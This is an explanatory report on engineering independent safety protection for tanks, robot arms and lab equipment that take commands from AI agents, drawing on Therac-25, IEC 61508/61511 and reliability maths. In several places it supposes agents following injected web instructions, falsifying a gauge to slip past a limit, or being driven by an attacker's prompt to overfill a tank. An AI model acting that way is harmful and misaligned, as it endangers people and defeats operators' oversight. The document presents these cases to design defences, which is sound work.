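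In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective and asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. The agency concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan added the interlock, an independent position sensor, and a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. The circuit mattered because checking the turntable's position alone might not have prevented the accidents at Tyler, where the turntable had moved to a valid position. The plan also turned dose-related pauses into full stops. According to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (2003), the refitted machines had no further reported accidents, but AECL changed so much at once that it is unclear from this record which change mattered most.

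Leveson and Turner advise designers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control, and not to build a system in which one software error can be catastrophic. They hold the software only partly to blame, and also criticise AECL's poor follow-up of accident reports, its software practices and its unrealistic risk estimates.

### Whose commands the device accepts

A device must also control who may command it. It first has to verify the sender's identity, preferably with a cryptographic key, because an intruder can imitate a network address. CISA advises plants to log an AI system under a different identity from ordinary users and machines. Investigators can then tell the agent's commands from an operator's, and the device can give the agent fewer rights. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) also covers identity and access controls,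 as part of its guidance on running industrial equipment without trusting a connection just because it comes from inside the network.

Authentication shows who sent a command but not whether the command is sensible. An agent that has followed malicious instructions from a web page still has valid credentials, so the limits must apply to authenticated commands too.

Under the principle of least privilege, each sender gets only the rights its task requires. An agent that fills the storage tank needs to read the level and request a valve opening. It does not need to calibrate the gauge and should not be able to, because an agent that could make the gauge show 3.0 m when the water was at 3.9 m could bypass the limit without changing it.

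The device should also accept commands from only one sender at a time. The Therac-25's program let several tasks use the same memory without proper coordination, which is how a correction could reach the turntable but not the beam. Similarly, if an agent and an operator adjust the same machine, it can end up with some settings from each. A person at the equipment should be able to take control from the current sender, and the device should apply a command with several parts either completely or not at all. The protective system can act regardless of who holds control.

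Finally, there should be no remote way to change or bypass the protection. But manufacturers need to correct faults, and sending engineers to thousands of scattered devices is expensive. A reasonable compromise is to update only the ordinary firmware remotely. Changing the protective settings should require someone at the device to turn a key, and the protection should be tested afterwards. Where even this costs too much, the protection should be simple enough that it rarely needs an update.

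### Hardware or well-engineered software?

The argument for hardware is that it can fail in fewer ways than software. A float switch can stick, corrode or come loose, and an engineer can test for each of these. Leveson and Turner point out that errors in software design are much harder to find, and the Therac-25 had run for thousands of hours without its software errors showing up. Hardware can also be badly designed. On the Therac-25, the plunger that locked the turntable could extend when the turntable was far out of position, giving a false signal.

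Software can express limits that a relay cannot. The storage tank's full rule allows slow filling above 3.6 m, but a single float switch detects only whether the water has reached the switch. To be safe at full flow with the slow valve, the switch must act at 3.6 m, which leaves the top tenth of the tank unused. A fixed stop may not work at all where a robot must keep a speed-dependent distance from people.

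Safety software can do exactly what its specification demands and still enforce the wrong limit. In her review *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that almost all software-related accidents have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She wants protection both in the software and in the system around it, and warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A buyer should therefore trace an interlock's wiring before accepting that it is "hardware".

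AECL's later safety review offers a workable way to decide when software limits need hardware backup. An outside consultant inspected the code for the most hazardous functions. The consultant found no way for the beam shut-off and dose calibration code to produce a wrong result, and AECL added no further hardware interlocks for those functions. The code for scanning the beam and selecting its energy was too complex to give high confidence, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner doubted that any of this code was as straightforward as the review claimed, but they approved of the cautious approach. An agent-controlled device likewise needs a hardware limit if independent reviewers cannot become confident in its safety software.

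Programmable chips may offer a middle course. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, propose that agents reason in software while a programmable chip enforces authorisation and timing, and separate circuits limit the actuators. They have not presented a prototype. The chip's maker would still have to control who can reprogram it.

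For most devices, it is best to use both software and hardware limits and let the hardware override the software. Suppose the tank gets a second valve that stops the inflow within 2 seconds. At full flow, the water rises 0.04 m in that time, so a float switch wired to this valve can sit at 3.96 m. Software can then use its more flexible rule to manage filling below that level, and a software error would cause a shutdown instead of a flood.

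## What must the device do when the agent fails or falls silent?

Limits and interlocks deal with bad commands, but an agent can also cause harm by sending no command. Its network connection may drop, the company that runs the model may have an outage, or a script may crash while a valve is open. Sometimes the agent is only slow to make its next decision. The device cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to reach a safe state without help from the agent.

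### What counts as safe

No single state is safe for every device, so IEC (2003), the international body for electrical standards, requires the designers of protective systems in process plants to define a safe state for each safety function. The designers must also look for states that are safe separately but dangerous together. For example, venting to a shared flare protects each vessel, but several vessels venting at once may overload the flare.

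Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* defines the safe state of the company's robot arms as stopped with drive power removed. The arm enters this state if it exceeds a safety limit or the safety system detects a fault in itself. This is an example of fail-safe design, in which losing power or a signal puts the device in a safe state. The storage tank's valve would be fail-safe if a spring closed it and only a live signal could hold it open. A cut wire, a failed controller or a power failure would then stop the inflow.

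Some equipment becomes dangerous when it loses power or pressure. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, warns that an arm may drop on a worker if a hydraulic line leaks. The emergency stop on a Universal Robots arm also cuts power to the tool, so a gripper that needs power to hold a flask would drop it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine must not drop or eject anything it holds when its power or network connection fails. If part of a protective system needs power to fail safe, IEC requires a backup supply and a way to detect both a broken circuit and a loss of power.

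### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Motor power afterwards | Example on a Universal Robots arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | A joint exceeds its factory torque limit |
| 1 | The motors brake, then power goes off | Off | Someone presses the emergency stop |
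| 2 | The motors brake and then hold their position | On | A protective device, such as a light curtain, signals a stop |

A machine can keep moving after a category 0 stop because, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains, a motor without power may coast. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to keep out of the machine's working area while the motor coasts. A category 1 stop can be quicker because the motors brake the machine, but it needs a working control system. That may be why RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, for a modular robot, specifies a category 1 stop when someone triggers a safety function and a category 0 stop when the system detects an error. RobCo's robot cuts the power 300 milliseconds after a category 1 stop begins. The *Product manual* for ABB's IRC5 robot controller gives a delay of about one second.

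A category 2 stop suits a brief loss of contact because the arm can resume its path afterwards. The motors stay powered, though, so the machine has to keep checking that it is stationary. The standard does not allow category 2 for an emergency stop. An emergency stop must also override all other functions in every mode, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL.

### When stopping is the danger

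Fail-operational equipment continues a basic version of its job after a failure. An insulin pump may return to a preset rate when it loses the software that adjusts the dose. A laboratory hotplate with a magnetic stirrer can offer both designs. IKA's *C-MAG HS 7 control Betriebsanleitung* describes two modes the user can choose between for when the computer stops sending messages. In one, the hotplate switches off the heating and stirring. In the other, it changes to a preset safe temperature and speed, which is better for a mixture that would overheat in places if the stirring stopped. The chemist has to choose because the hotplate has no information about what is in the flask.

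Continued operation is harder to guarantee than a stop. A spring can close a valve without power or a controller, but a stirrer needs both to keep turning. Continued operation also needs a time limit. The IEC lets a plant keep running while staff repair one faulty part of a protective system that can tolerate the fault. If they do not finish within the repair time assumed in the reliability calculation, the plant must go to a safe state.

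The 1994 accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows the danger of continuing to operate for too long. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) describes how lightning started a fire and the refinery shut down every process unit except the catalytic cracker. About five hours later, during a cascade of alarms and attempts to restart a compressor, a pipe ruptured and released 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion and fire injured 26 people. One of the failings listed in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* was trying to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

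A safe state can also become unsafe over time. Kenexis gives the example of an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the hydrogen pressure gets too high, opening a vent makes the electrolyser safe. But if the vent stays open, air eventually flows back in and forms an explosive mixture, so the vent has to close again automatically.

### Detecting that the agent has gone

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A watchdog timer on the device restarts at each heartbeat and triggers the fallback if none arrives in time. The EU regulation similarly requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

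A device for agents should have its watchdog on from the start and give the agent no way to change it, because a watchdog is of little use if the agent can leave it off. The IKA hotplate's watchdog stays off until the computer switches it on, and in the mode that keeps the stirrer turning, the computer can switch it off again with one command. Universal Robots' *rtde_set_watchdog* describes an optional watchdog that a robot program can set to stop, pause or do nothing when the signal is lost. The robot removes these watchdogs whenever the program stops.

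The timeout also needs to be longer than the normal interval between updates. The documentation of LiteX-CNC, firmware for machine-tool controllers, recommends at least 1.5 times that interval, because a shorter timeout causes false alarms.

A heartbeat proves only that the program sending it is running. If the driver sends the heartbeats, they will continue while the agent is stuck in a loop, but if the agent has to send each one itself, a minute of reasoning will look like a failure. It is better for the driver to send the heartbeats and for each command to have an expiry time. For example, the agent could ask for a valve to be half open for 30 seconds, after which the valve would close unless a new command had arrived. Each command should also include the time it was issued, so that the device can discard an old "open" command that arrives after the network recovers.

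The simplest response to silence is to hold the last value. This usually works for a setpoint, such as the thermostat's 60°C, but not for the storage tank's valve, which would go on filling the tank. Even holding a setpoint can be dangerous, because a hotplate can keep a solvent at the right temperature until the flask boils dry. Holding is acceptable only if the process would stay inside its safe envelope however long the silence lasted. Otherwise, a local controller should take over, using a target that engineers chose in advance.

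### Timeline of a lost connection

Suppose the storage tank is filling at full flow and has reached 3.1 m when the connection fails. The water is rising at 0.02 m/s, so it will reach the 4.0 m limit in 45 seconds. The driver normally sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the timeout is 15 seconds and the device checks its timer once a second.

| Time since last valid command | Event | Highest possible level |
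|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The device accepts the command, then the connection fails | 3.10 m |
| 15 s | The timeout expires | 3.40 m |
| 16 s | The device detects this and commands the valve to close | 3.42 m |
| 16–36 s | The valve closes | Rising to 3.82 m |
| 36 s | The inflow has stopped and the tank is in its safe state | 3.82 m |

The general condition is

timeout + detection delay + transition time < time until the process becomes hazardous

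Here the left side is 15 + 1 + 20 = 36 seconds, which leaves 9 seconds to spare. IEC likewise requires that, for certain faults in a protective system that must work continuously, detecting the fault and acting on it together take less time than the hazard takes to develop.

If the connection had failed at 3.3 m, the timeout alone would have let the water reach 4.02 m. The tank's level limit would prevent this by closing the valve at about 3.6 m, with or without the agent. The watchdog is still useful because it usually stops the filling before the water reaches that level.

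The condition also shows why an LLM is a poor source of heartbeats. If the agent sent one a minute, the timeout would have to be about 90 seconds. The water could rise 2.22 m before the inflow stopped, so the timeout would protect the tank only if the level was below 1.78 m when the connection failed.

A robot arm has much less time. Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* gives the frequency of the arm's control loop as up to 500 cycles a second. The time an arm needs to stop varies with its motion, so Universal Robots lets the user set a maximum stopping time. The arm continuously monitors how long it would need to stop and slows down if it might exceed that limit, so an engineer can use the limit as a fixed number in the calculation.

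### Why a stop should latch

A latched trip, like the pump's, stays in force until someone resets it. Kenexis illustrates the need for a latch with a fired heater whose fuel valves close when the gas pressure gets too high. Closing them can lower the measured pressure. Without a latch, the valves would then reopen, the pressure would rise and the cycle would repeat, with more fuel entering the heater each time. IEC therefore requires the process to stay in its safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the safety specification says otherwise.

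A reset should allow the device to be started again but should not start it. Under the EU regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must not start the machine. According to Kenexis, oil refineries often split the two steps between an operator in the control room, who resets the logic, and a colleague next to the pump, who presses the start button.

The reset mechanism must not be able to block the next trip. Kenexis describes a chemical plant in Ohio where staff had to lift a latch on each shutdown valve by hand. An ice storm cut the plant's power and froze the latches in place, so the valves could not move when the protective system tried to close them. Operators had to use the ordinary control valves instead, and the company then removed the latches.

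### Handing over to a person

Local control should always override the agent's. Under the EU regulation, using one control position must lock out all the others except their stop controls. Building controllers similarly rank commands by numbered priority. The device should also show who is in control, so that a technician does not adjust a machine that the agent is about to move.

Existing products can undermine this rule. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* lists a remote command that sets the robot's operating mode. After software uses this command, nobody can change the mode from the robot's own interface until the software releases control of the mode. Universal Robots intends the command for devices such as key-card readers mounted near the robot, and an agent should not have access to the command.

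Handover also takes time. In the tank example, a person who took over when the device detected the fault would have 9 seconds to find out what had happened and close the valve, which is too short to rely on. The device should therefore reach its safe state first and then call someone. If a plant depends on a person responding to an alarm to reach safety, IEC treats the alarm as part of the safety system, with the same need for independence. Adding more alarms does not help. HSE found that the number of alarms at Milford Haven made the operators' response less effective.

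The person who takes over must also know how to run the equipment manually, and CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill. It advises plants to plan how they would bypass or replace a failed AI system, and to set thresholds for returning to conventional control. Operators need to practise taking over while the agent is still working.

### May an agent resume after a stop?

Software can already restart some equipment after a stop. Universal Robots' *Stop recovery* sets out the steps for an arm that someone has put in remote-control mode. After a protective stop, which happens when the arm gets too close to a limit, software can unlock the arm and continue the program from where it stopped. After a safety fault, software can restart the safety system, turn the power on, release the brakes and run the program from the beginning. After an emergency stop, a person has to release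 the button.

People used these commands for unattended recovery before agents arrived. On the company's forum, a user named Jannis described a machine whose PLC responded to every protective stop by unlocking the arm and playing the program. The manufacturer tells users to investigate all such stops, but its software does little to enforce this. After 50 stops of one type on one joint within eight hours, the robot shows an error and cannot be unlocked for at least five seconds.

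There are good reasons to allow some automatic recovery. A stop at night can ruin an experiment even if its cause was harmless, and a person who clears dozens of stops a day may not investigate each one, as happened with the Therac-25 operators. Inspecting the equipment can also be dangerous. Kenexis notes that companies have tried to keep people away from the process since the accident at BP's Texas City refinery, and that some control rooms are now up to a mile from the plant.

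An agent that caused the stop may retry the same action. It may also lack the information to judge whether a restart is safe, for example if a technician is reaching into the machine where no camera can see. The EU regulation allows the human supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine to start it remotely only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. It seems reasonable to hold an agent to at least the same conditions.

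Who may restart a stopped device should depend on whether the device can verify that the cause of the stop has gone. RobCo allows one of its safeguard inputs to reset automatically when used with a suitable sensor, such as a laser scanner. The robot can then resume once a person has left the scanned area, without a decision from anyone, including the agent. If an arm stops because it came close to a limit, the agent could reasonably make one attempt to continue at lower speed, provided the device counts the attempts and then locks. After an emergency stop, a safety fault or a trip by the independent protection, a person should find the cause and reset the device using a control that the agent cannot operate. The agent can help by collecting the logs and suggesting what went wrong.

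## How reliable must the protection be?

The storage tank's protection can fail too. Its float switch can corrode or the second valve can seize, and nobody may notice until the water is too high. Engineers therefore set a numerical limit on how often a safety function may fail. For a device that takes commands from an agent, that limit depends partly on how often the agent triggers the protection.

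### Two measures of failure

A dangerous failure prevents a safety function from acting when it should. A switch that trips for no reason is a nuisance, but it fails safely. If the device itself detects a dangerous failure, it can stop at once, so most of the risk comes from dangerous failures that stay hidden until the safety function is tested or needed.

Engineers usually estimate the rate of these failures by adding up the rates for each component. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses hypothetical but realistic rates of 1 failure per million hours for a pressure sensor, 0.1 for the logic and 3 for a valve. The valve accounts for almost three-quarters of the total, so making the logic more reliable would barely reduce it.

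Suppose the tank's switch and second valve together have 2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours (2×10⁻⁶ per hour), and a technician tests them once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance that the protection has failed is zero just after a test and rises to 2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 = 0.0175 just before the next one. The average is half of that:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.0088

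This average, the PFD, is the chance that the protection will not work when a demand arrives at a random moment. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that it is also the average fraction of time the protection is out of action, here about three days a year. The PFD's inverse, the risk reduction factor, is 114 here, so the protection fails on about one demand in 114.

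The PFD suits protection that rarely has to act. When demands are frequent, one will probably arrive before anyone has found and repaired a failure, so a more useful measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, or PFH (from an older name, "probability of failure per hour"). For the tank, the PFH is 2×10⁻⁶.

Each safety integrity level (SIL) has a band for each of the two measures. The last column gives the nearest performance level, a grade that machine builders use.

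| SIL | PFD, for demands up to once a year | PFH, for more frequent or continuous demand | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b or c |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | None |

The tank's protection is in the SIL 2 band if demands are rare and the SIL 1 band if they are frequent. A SIL also depends on how the maker designed and checked the system, so the numbers alone are not enough to claim one.

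### Performance levels and a real robot arm

Performance levels come from ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. They run from a, the least reliable, to e. The standard also sorts designs into categories, from B to 4, by how well they withstand faults. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. Performance levels and SILs overlap enough that Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Performance* rates the same robot safety modules at both SIL 2 and performance level d, Category 3.

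Universal Robots rates its arms' safety functions at the same performance level and category, with fewer than 1.8×10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for each function. For one function on one arm, that is at most one dangerous failure in about 630 years on average, but a company with 1,000 arms should expect up to 1.6 a year in each function. The figure is a PFH, so it already allows for frequent demands, which matters because an agent may run an arm into its speed limit many times a day.

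The figure covers only the arm. If a builder adds a door switch to stop the arm, the switch's failure rate must be added to the arm's. A switch with 2×10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour would bring the total to as much as 2.18×10⁻⁶, which is only in the band for level c. The arm's safety functions also limit only quantities such as position, speed and force, so none of them would detect that the gripper is carrying an open beaker of acid.

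### Layers of protection analysis

Engineers in process plants often use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which SIL a safety function needs. They estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence and multiply by the chance that each independent layer of protection fails. Then they compare the result with the frequency of harm that the company or regulator will tolerate.

Suppose the tank's owner will tolerate a harmful spill once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The ordinary control system overfills the tank once in ten years, the protection has a PFD of 0.0088, and a basin around the tank fails to contain one overflow in ten:

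0.1 × 0.0088 × 0.1 = 0.000088 harmful spills a year

This is just inside the target. With a PFD of 0.02, which is SIL 1, the protection would miss it.

The figure of once in ten years is a convention. IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants, sets the same limit as HSE on the lowest failure rate that can be claimed for an ordinary control system. The limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which most companies round to 0.1 a year. Ed Marszal, who runs Kenexis and helps to write the standard, considers the figure pessimistic for most control loops, because a plant with 100 of them would have ten such failures a year. He still defends it, partly because people can change an ordinary control system without formal review. Anyone who claims a lower rate is also claiming that the controller meets SIL 1, and has to design and maintain it to that standard.

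An ordinary control system can also act as a layer of protection. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, where liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the flame down to a minimum, which protects the tubes and avoids a long restart, while a separate safety system is ready to put the flame out.

Under IEC 61511, a protection layer that wasn't developed to the standard for safety systems can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, however well it has performed. Even for that, the layer must be tested regularly, protected against tampering and independent of whatever started the event. This cap applies to the limits in a tank controller's ordinary firmware. It also applies to software that checks an agent's commands, unless its makers develop it to the standard for safety systems.

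### When an agent makes more demands

The tank's analysis assumed one demand on the protection in ten years. That assumption is unjustified for an agent, which might overfill the tank every week while experimenting with faster ways to fill it.

A failure of the protection causes harm only if a demand arrives before the next test. If failures and demands both occur at random, with d demands a year and a test every T years, then

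hazard rate = failure rate × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)]

When demands are rare, the hazard rate is almost equal to the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. When demands are frequent, the bracketed term approaches 1, so the hazard rate approaches the failure rate, 0.0175 a year.

| Demands on the tank's protection | Demand rate × PFD | Hazard rate from the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.00088 a year | 0.00085 a year |
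| One a year | 0.0088 | 0.0064 |
| One a month | 0.11 | 0.0161 |
| One a week | 0.46 | 0.0172 |

When demands come once a week instead of once in ten years, they are 520 times more frequent, but the hazard rate rises about 20 times, from once in more than 1,100 years to once in 58 years. After allowing for the basin, the rate of harmful spills from the tank is 0.0017 a year, which is 17 times the owner's target. For frequent demand, the same hardware meets only SIL 1.

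The simple multiplication in the middle column would predict an overflow about every two years, even though the protection fails only once in 57 years. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* explains that under IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, this approximation is meant for demands at least ten times rarer than tests. Misusing the formula also creates an apparent paradox at the boundary of one demand a year, where slightly rarer demands can drop protection that goes untested for 20 years from SIL 3 to SIL 2. *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) describes the division into low and high demand as hard to justify, and *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) proposes a general expression for both. Calculating the hazard rate is safer than relying on the category for an agent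 whose demand rate may change from month to month.

Testing more often, the usual remedy for unreliable protection, works poorly here. Monthly tests would cut the hazard rate about twelvefold if there were one demand every ten years, but by only a fifth if there were one a week. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, protection with five demands a year and a strict target would need about 90 tests a year, which would wear out the equipment.

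Filtering the agent's commands has a similar weakness. If the controller's own limit stopped nine out of ten overfills, the protection would still face about five demands a year, and the hazard rate would fall only from 0.0172 to 0.0142. To return to one demand in ten years, the limit would have to cut demands by a factor of 520, far more than the 10 that IEC 61511 allows. A layer that acts after the protection has failed, such as the basin, still provides its full risk reduction. Lundteigen and colleagues therefore suggest treating the failure of frequently used protection as the event that starts the LOPA and counting only the layers behind it.

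The remaining option is better protection. IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function to keep working after one hardware fault if demands on it are frequent, but not if they are rare. Suppose the tank gets a second switch and valve, either set can stop the inflow, and a tenth of each set's failures have a cause that disables both. With a yearly test, both sets would be out of action at once about 2.3×10⁻⁷ times an hour. That rate is within the SIL 2 range for frequent demands, and it lowers the ceiling to about 0.002 a year. There would also be more false trips, because either switch could stop the filling.

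### The assumptions behind the ceiling

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that every test finds every failure, and that a repair makes the protection as good as new. They also assume that the equipment stops as soon as anyone discovers a failure and does not restart until the repair is complete.

The last assumption matters most. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015) simulated protection that failed about once a year and took about two days to repair. With 10,000 demands a year, the simulated plant had about one hazardous event a year if it stopped for repairs and about 51 if it kept running. On the tank, the hazard rate would roughly double if a repair took a week and the agent kept working.

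It is even worse if nobody notices that the protection failed to act. An overflowing tank is obvious, but a heater that briefly exceeds its limit may leave no trace. The protection would then stay broken until the yearly test, with harm every week, and the average would be the 0.46 events a year in the middle column of the table. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in a paper also titled *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, stress that a demand counts as a test only if the operator records it and checks the components. This check is essential with two sets of protection, because one can fail unnoticed while the other still works. A device for agents should therefore log every demand, confirm that each part responded, and lock if any part did not.

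### A limit on harm that does not depend on the agent

Under these conditions, the ceiling holds for any demand rate. Each hazardous event needs a failure of the protection, and each failure can lead to only one event before the equipment stops, so there cannot be more events than failures. A manufacturer can therefore state a maximum hazard rate for the tank without estimating how often the agent is wrong, and the figure stays valid when the agent's developer replaces the model.

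The agent must have no way to disable the protection, the protection must cover the hazard, and the ceiling must be low enough. Without the basin, if the owner still wanted no more than one spill in 10,000 years, the protection could have at most about 1.1×10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 3. If protection that reliable is too expensive, the owner needs evidence about the agent showing that demands on the protection will be rare.

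The IEC requires plants to check during operation whether the real demand rate matches the rate assumed in the risk assessment. When an agent is in control, this check should start on the first day, because a week of frequent trips is enough to disprove an assumed rate of one demand in ten years, although confirming that rate takes far longer.

### What testing can prove

If an agent's true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials show only that the agent probably makes a dangerous error less than 3% of the time, and lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean trials.

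The same rule applies to hours of operation:

| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed |
|---|---|
| No more than one failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (about four months) |
| No more than one in 100,000 hours, the limit for an ordinary control system | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| No more than one in a million hours | 3 million hours (342 years) |

A thousand identical devices could collect 3 million hours in about four months, but a single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that changed software is a new item, so any change would restart the count, and developers replace LLMs far more often than every 34 years.

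Hardware protection avoids most of this problem because engineers have years of records for similar switches and valves, and can test each part directly. Nobody has comparable records for the components of an LLM's judgement.

### Adversarial and correlated errors

The 3/n rule is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. IEC's *Reliability testing* (2023) similarly assumes that equipment's times to failure are independent and follow the same distribution.

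Trials of agents can easily violate the assumption of independence. Suppose a developer runs 100 different tasks 100 times each, with no dangerous errors. If the outcome depends mainly on the task, there are about 100 independent trials instead of 10,000, and the upper bound on the rate of dangerous errors is 3% instead of 0.03%. Running the same model on a thousand devices has the same weakness, since one misleading phrase in a device description could cause the same error on all of them on the same day.

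An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption. Conventional software that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, so its failures seem random only because inputs arrive unpredictably. This is largely true of LLMs too, although their responses vary more. A prompt that makes an agent overfill the tank might turn up once in a billion ordinary requests, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. No number of ordinary trials can put a useful bound on that risk. Since 2016, IEC 61511 has required a separate assessment of deliberate attacks, which Kenexis contrasts with the older focus on random equipment failures and human errors.

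The ceiling of 0.0175 a year on the hazard rate is more robust than the figure of 0.00085, which assumes that demands arrive independently of failures. An attacker who could tell when the protection had failed would wait for that moment, but could cause no more hazardous events than there were failures, so the ceiling would still hold.

An attacker or a persistent agent can still raise the ceiling by causing failures. Opening and closing a valve thousands of times wears it out, and the failure rate in the calculation is for normal use. The device should therefore lock and call for an inspection if an agent triggers the protection too often. The failure rates above also cover only random hardware faults, not software errors. If a sequence of commands makes the safety program fail, an agent that finds the sequence can repeat it, and a yearly test of the switch and valve would not reveal the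 error.

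## What does certification require in industrial control?

A plant owner who buys a safety valve or a robot arm cannot easily check the maker's reliability figures. Certification gives the owner formal confirmation that a product meets stated requirements. But no single certificate covers a whole installation. The valve may have one and the controller another, and neither shows whether the owner chose the right trip level for the tank.

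### Five standards and their users

| Standard | What it covers | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry | Makers of safety equipment |
| IEC 61511 | Protective systems in process plants | Plant owners and their engineering contractors |
| ISO 13849 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | Machine builders |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots (Part 1) and the cells they work in (Part 2) | Robot makers and installers |
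| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems against attack | Makers, installers and plant owners |

IEC 61508, IEC 61511, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on systems that detect and respond to hazardous situations. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes IEC 61508 as the manufacturer's standard and IEC 61511 as the end user's. The maker of a safety controller has it certified to IEC 61508, and the plant owner then combines certified products under IEC 61511. Machine builders may use IEC 62061, which is closer to IEC 61508, instead of ISO 13849. Both exist because ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061 was introduced.

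ISO 10218 adds requirements specific to robots, such as how an arm must stop and how fast it may move near people. The 2025 edition also covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts in their hazard analysis but leaves the countermeasures to IEC 62443. That standard divides a plant into zones, controls the connections between them and grades protection from 1 to 4 according to the attacker's skill and resources. A high SIL is therefore no evidence that an intruder can't send commands through the agent's connection.

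### What is law, and who certifies?

All five standards are voluntary in themselves. IEC publications are recommendations, and IEC (2025) states that it leaves attesting conformity to independent bodies. A standard becomes binding when a contract or law requires it, or when a regulator treats it as the normal way to meet a legal duty. In the United States, for example, OSHA's rule for plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals makes hazard analysis and management of change legal duties.

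EU law sets the requirements a machine must meet. A maker who follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. ISO 13849 has had this status for machinery. IEC 61508 has not been harmonised under any EU directive, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), although makers of complex safety equipment use it widely.

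The type of product determines who certifies it. Independent companies such as exida and the German TÜV group issue safety integrity level (SIL) certificates for components. Most machine makers assess their own machines and sign a declaration that lets them apply the CE mark. For a process plant, independent assessors write a report listing their findings and the people who must address them.

### Taking the tank through the safety lifecycle

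IEC 61508 divides the life of a protective system into 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. For the storage tank, the work starts by defining the equipment under control: the tank, its supply pump and the valve that the agent uses. Engineers leave the protection out of this definition because they don't yet know what protection the tank needs.

The people who design, operate and maintain the equipment then meet for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They ask what would happen if each flow were too high, too low, reversed or absent. Lundteigen notes that the method also works for control loops and sequences of actions. The team can therefore apply it to an agent by asking what would happen if each command the agent may send came early, late, twice or in the wrong order.

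Next, the team uses a method such as layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to divide the necessary risk reduction among the protective system, the basin and any other measures. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a single safety function rather than the whole system, so preventing an overflow might need SIL 2, while keeping the pump from running dry might need no SIL.

The safety requirements specification records the result. For the tank, it might state that when the water reaches 3.96 m, the second valve must close within 2 seconds and stay closed until a person resets it. It should also record how often the engineers expect this to happen. The specification is mandatory, and the owner must keep it up to date while the tank is in use.

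The SIL then determines how strict the design rules are. For safety software, IEC 61508 discourages features that are hard to verify, such as pointers and recursion. Lundteigen describes an ABB safety controller, certified by TÜV SÜD, that doesn't allow loops in safety programs written in one of the permitted languages. The programming tool can block programs that break a rule from being loaded. An agent that writes a new script whenever it needs one could not work under these restrictions, which is another reason to keep it on the control side.

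IEC 61511 describes five stages of independent assessment:

| Stage | When | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | During design, before installation | No, but design errors cost more to correct later |
| 3 | Before start-up | Yes |
| 4 | At intervals during operation, for example every five years | Yes |
| 5 | Before dismantling | Lundteigen does not list it as mandatory |

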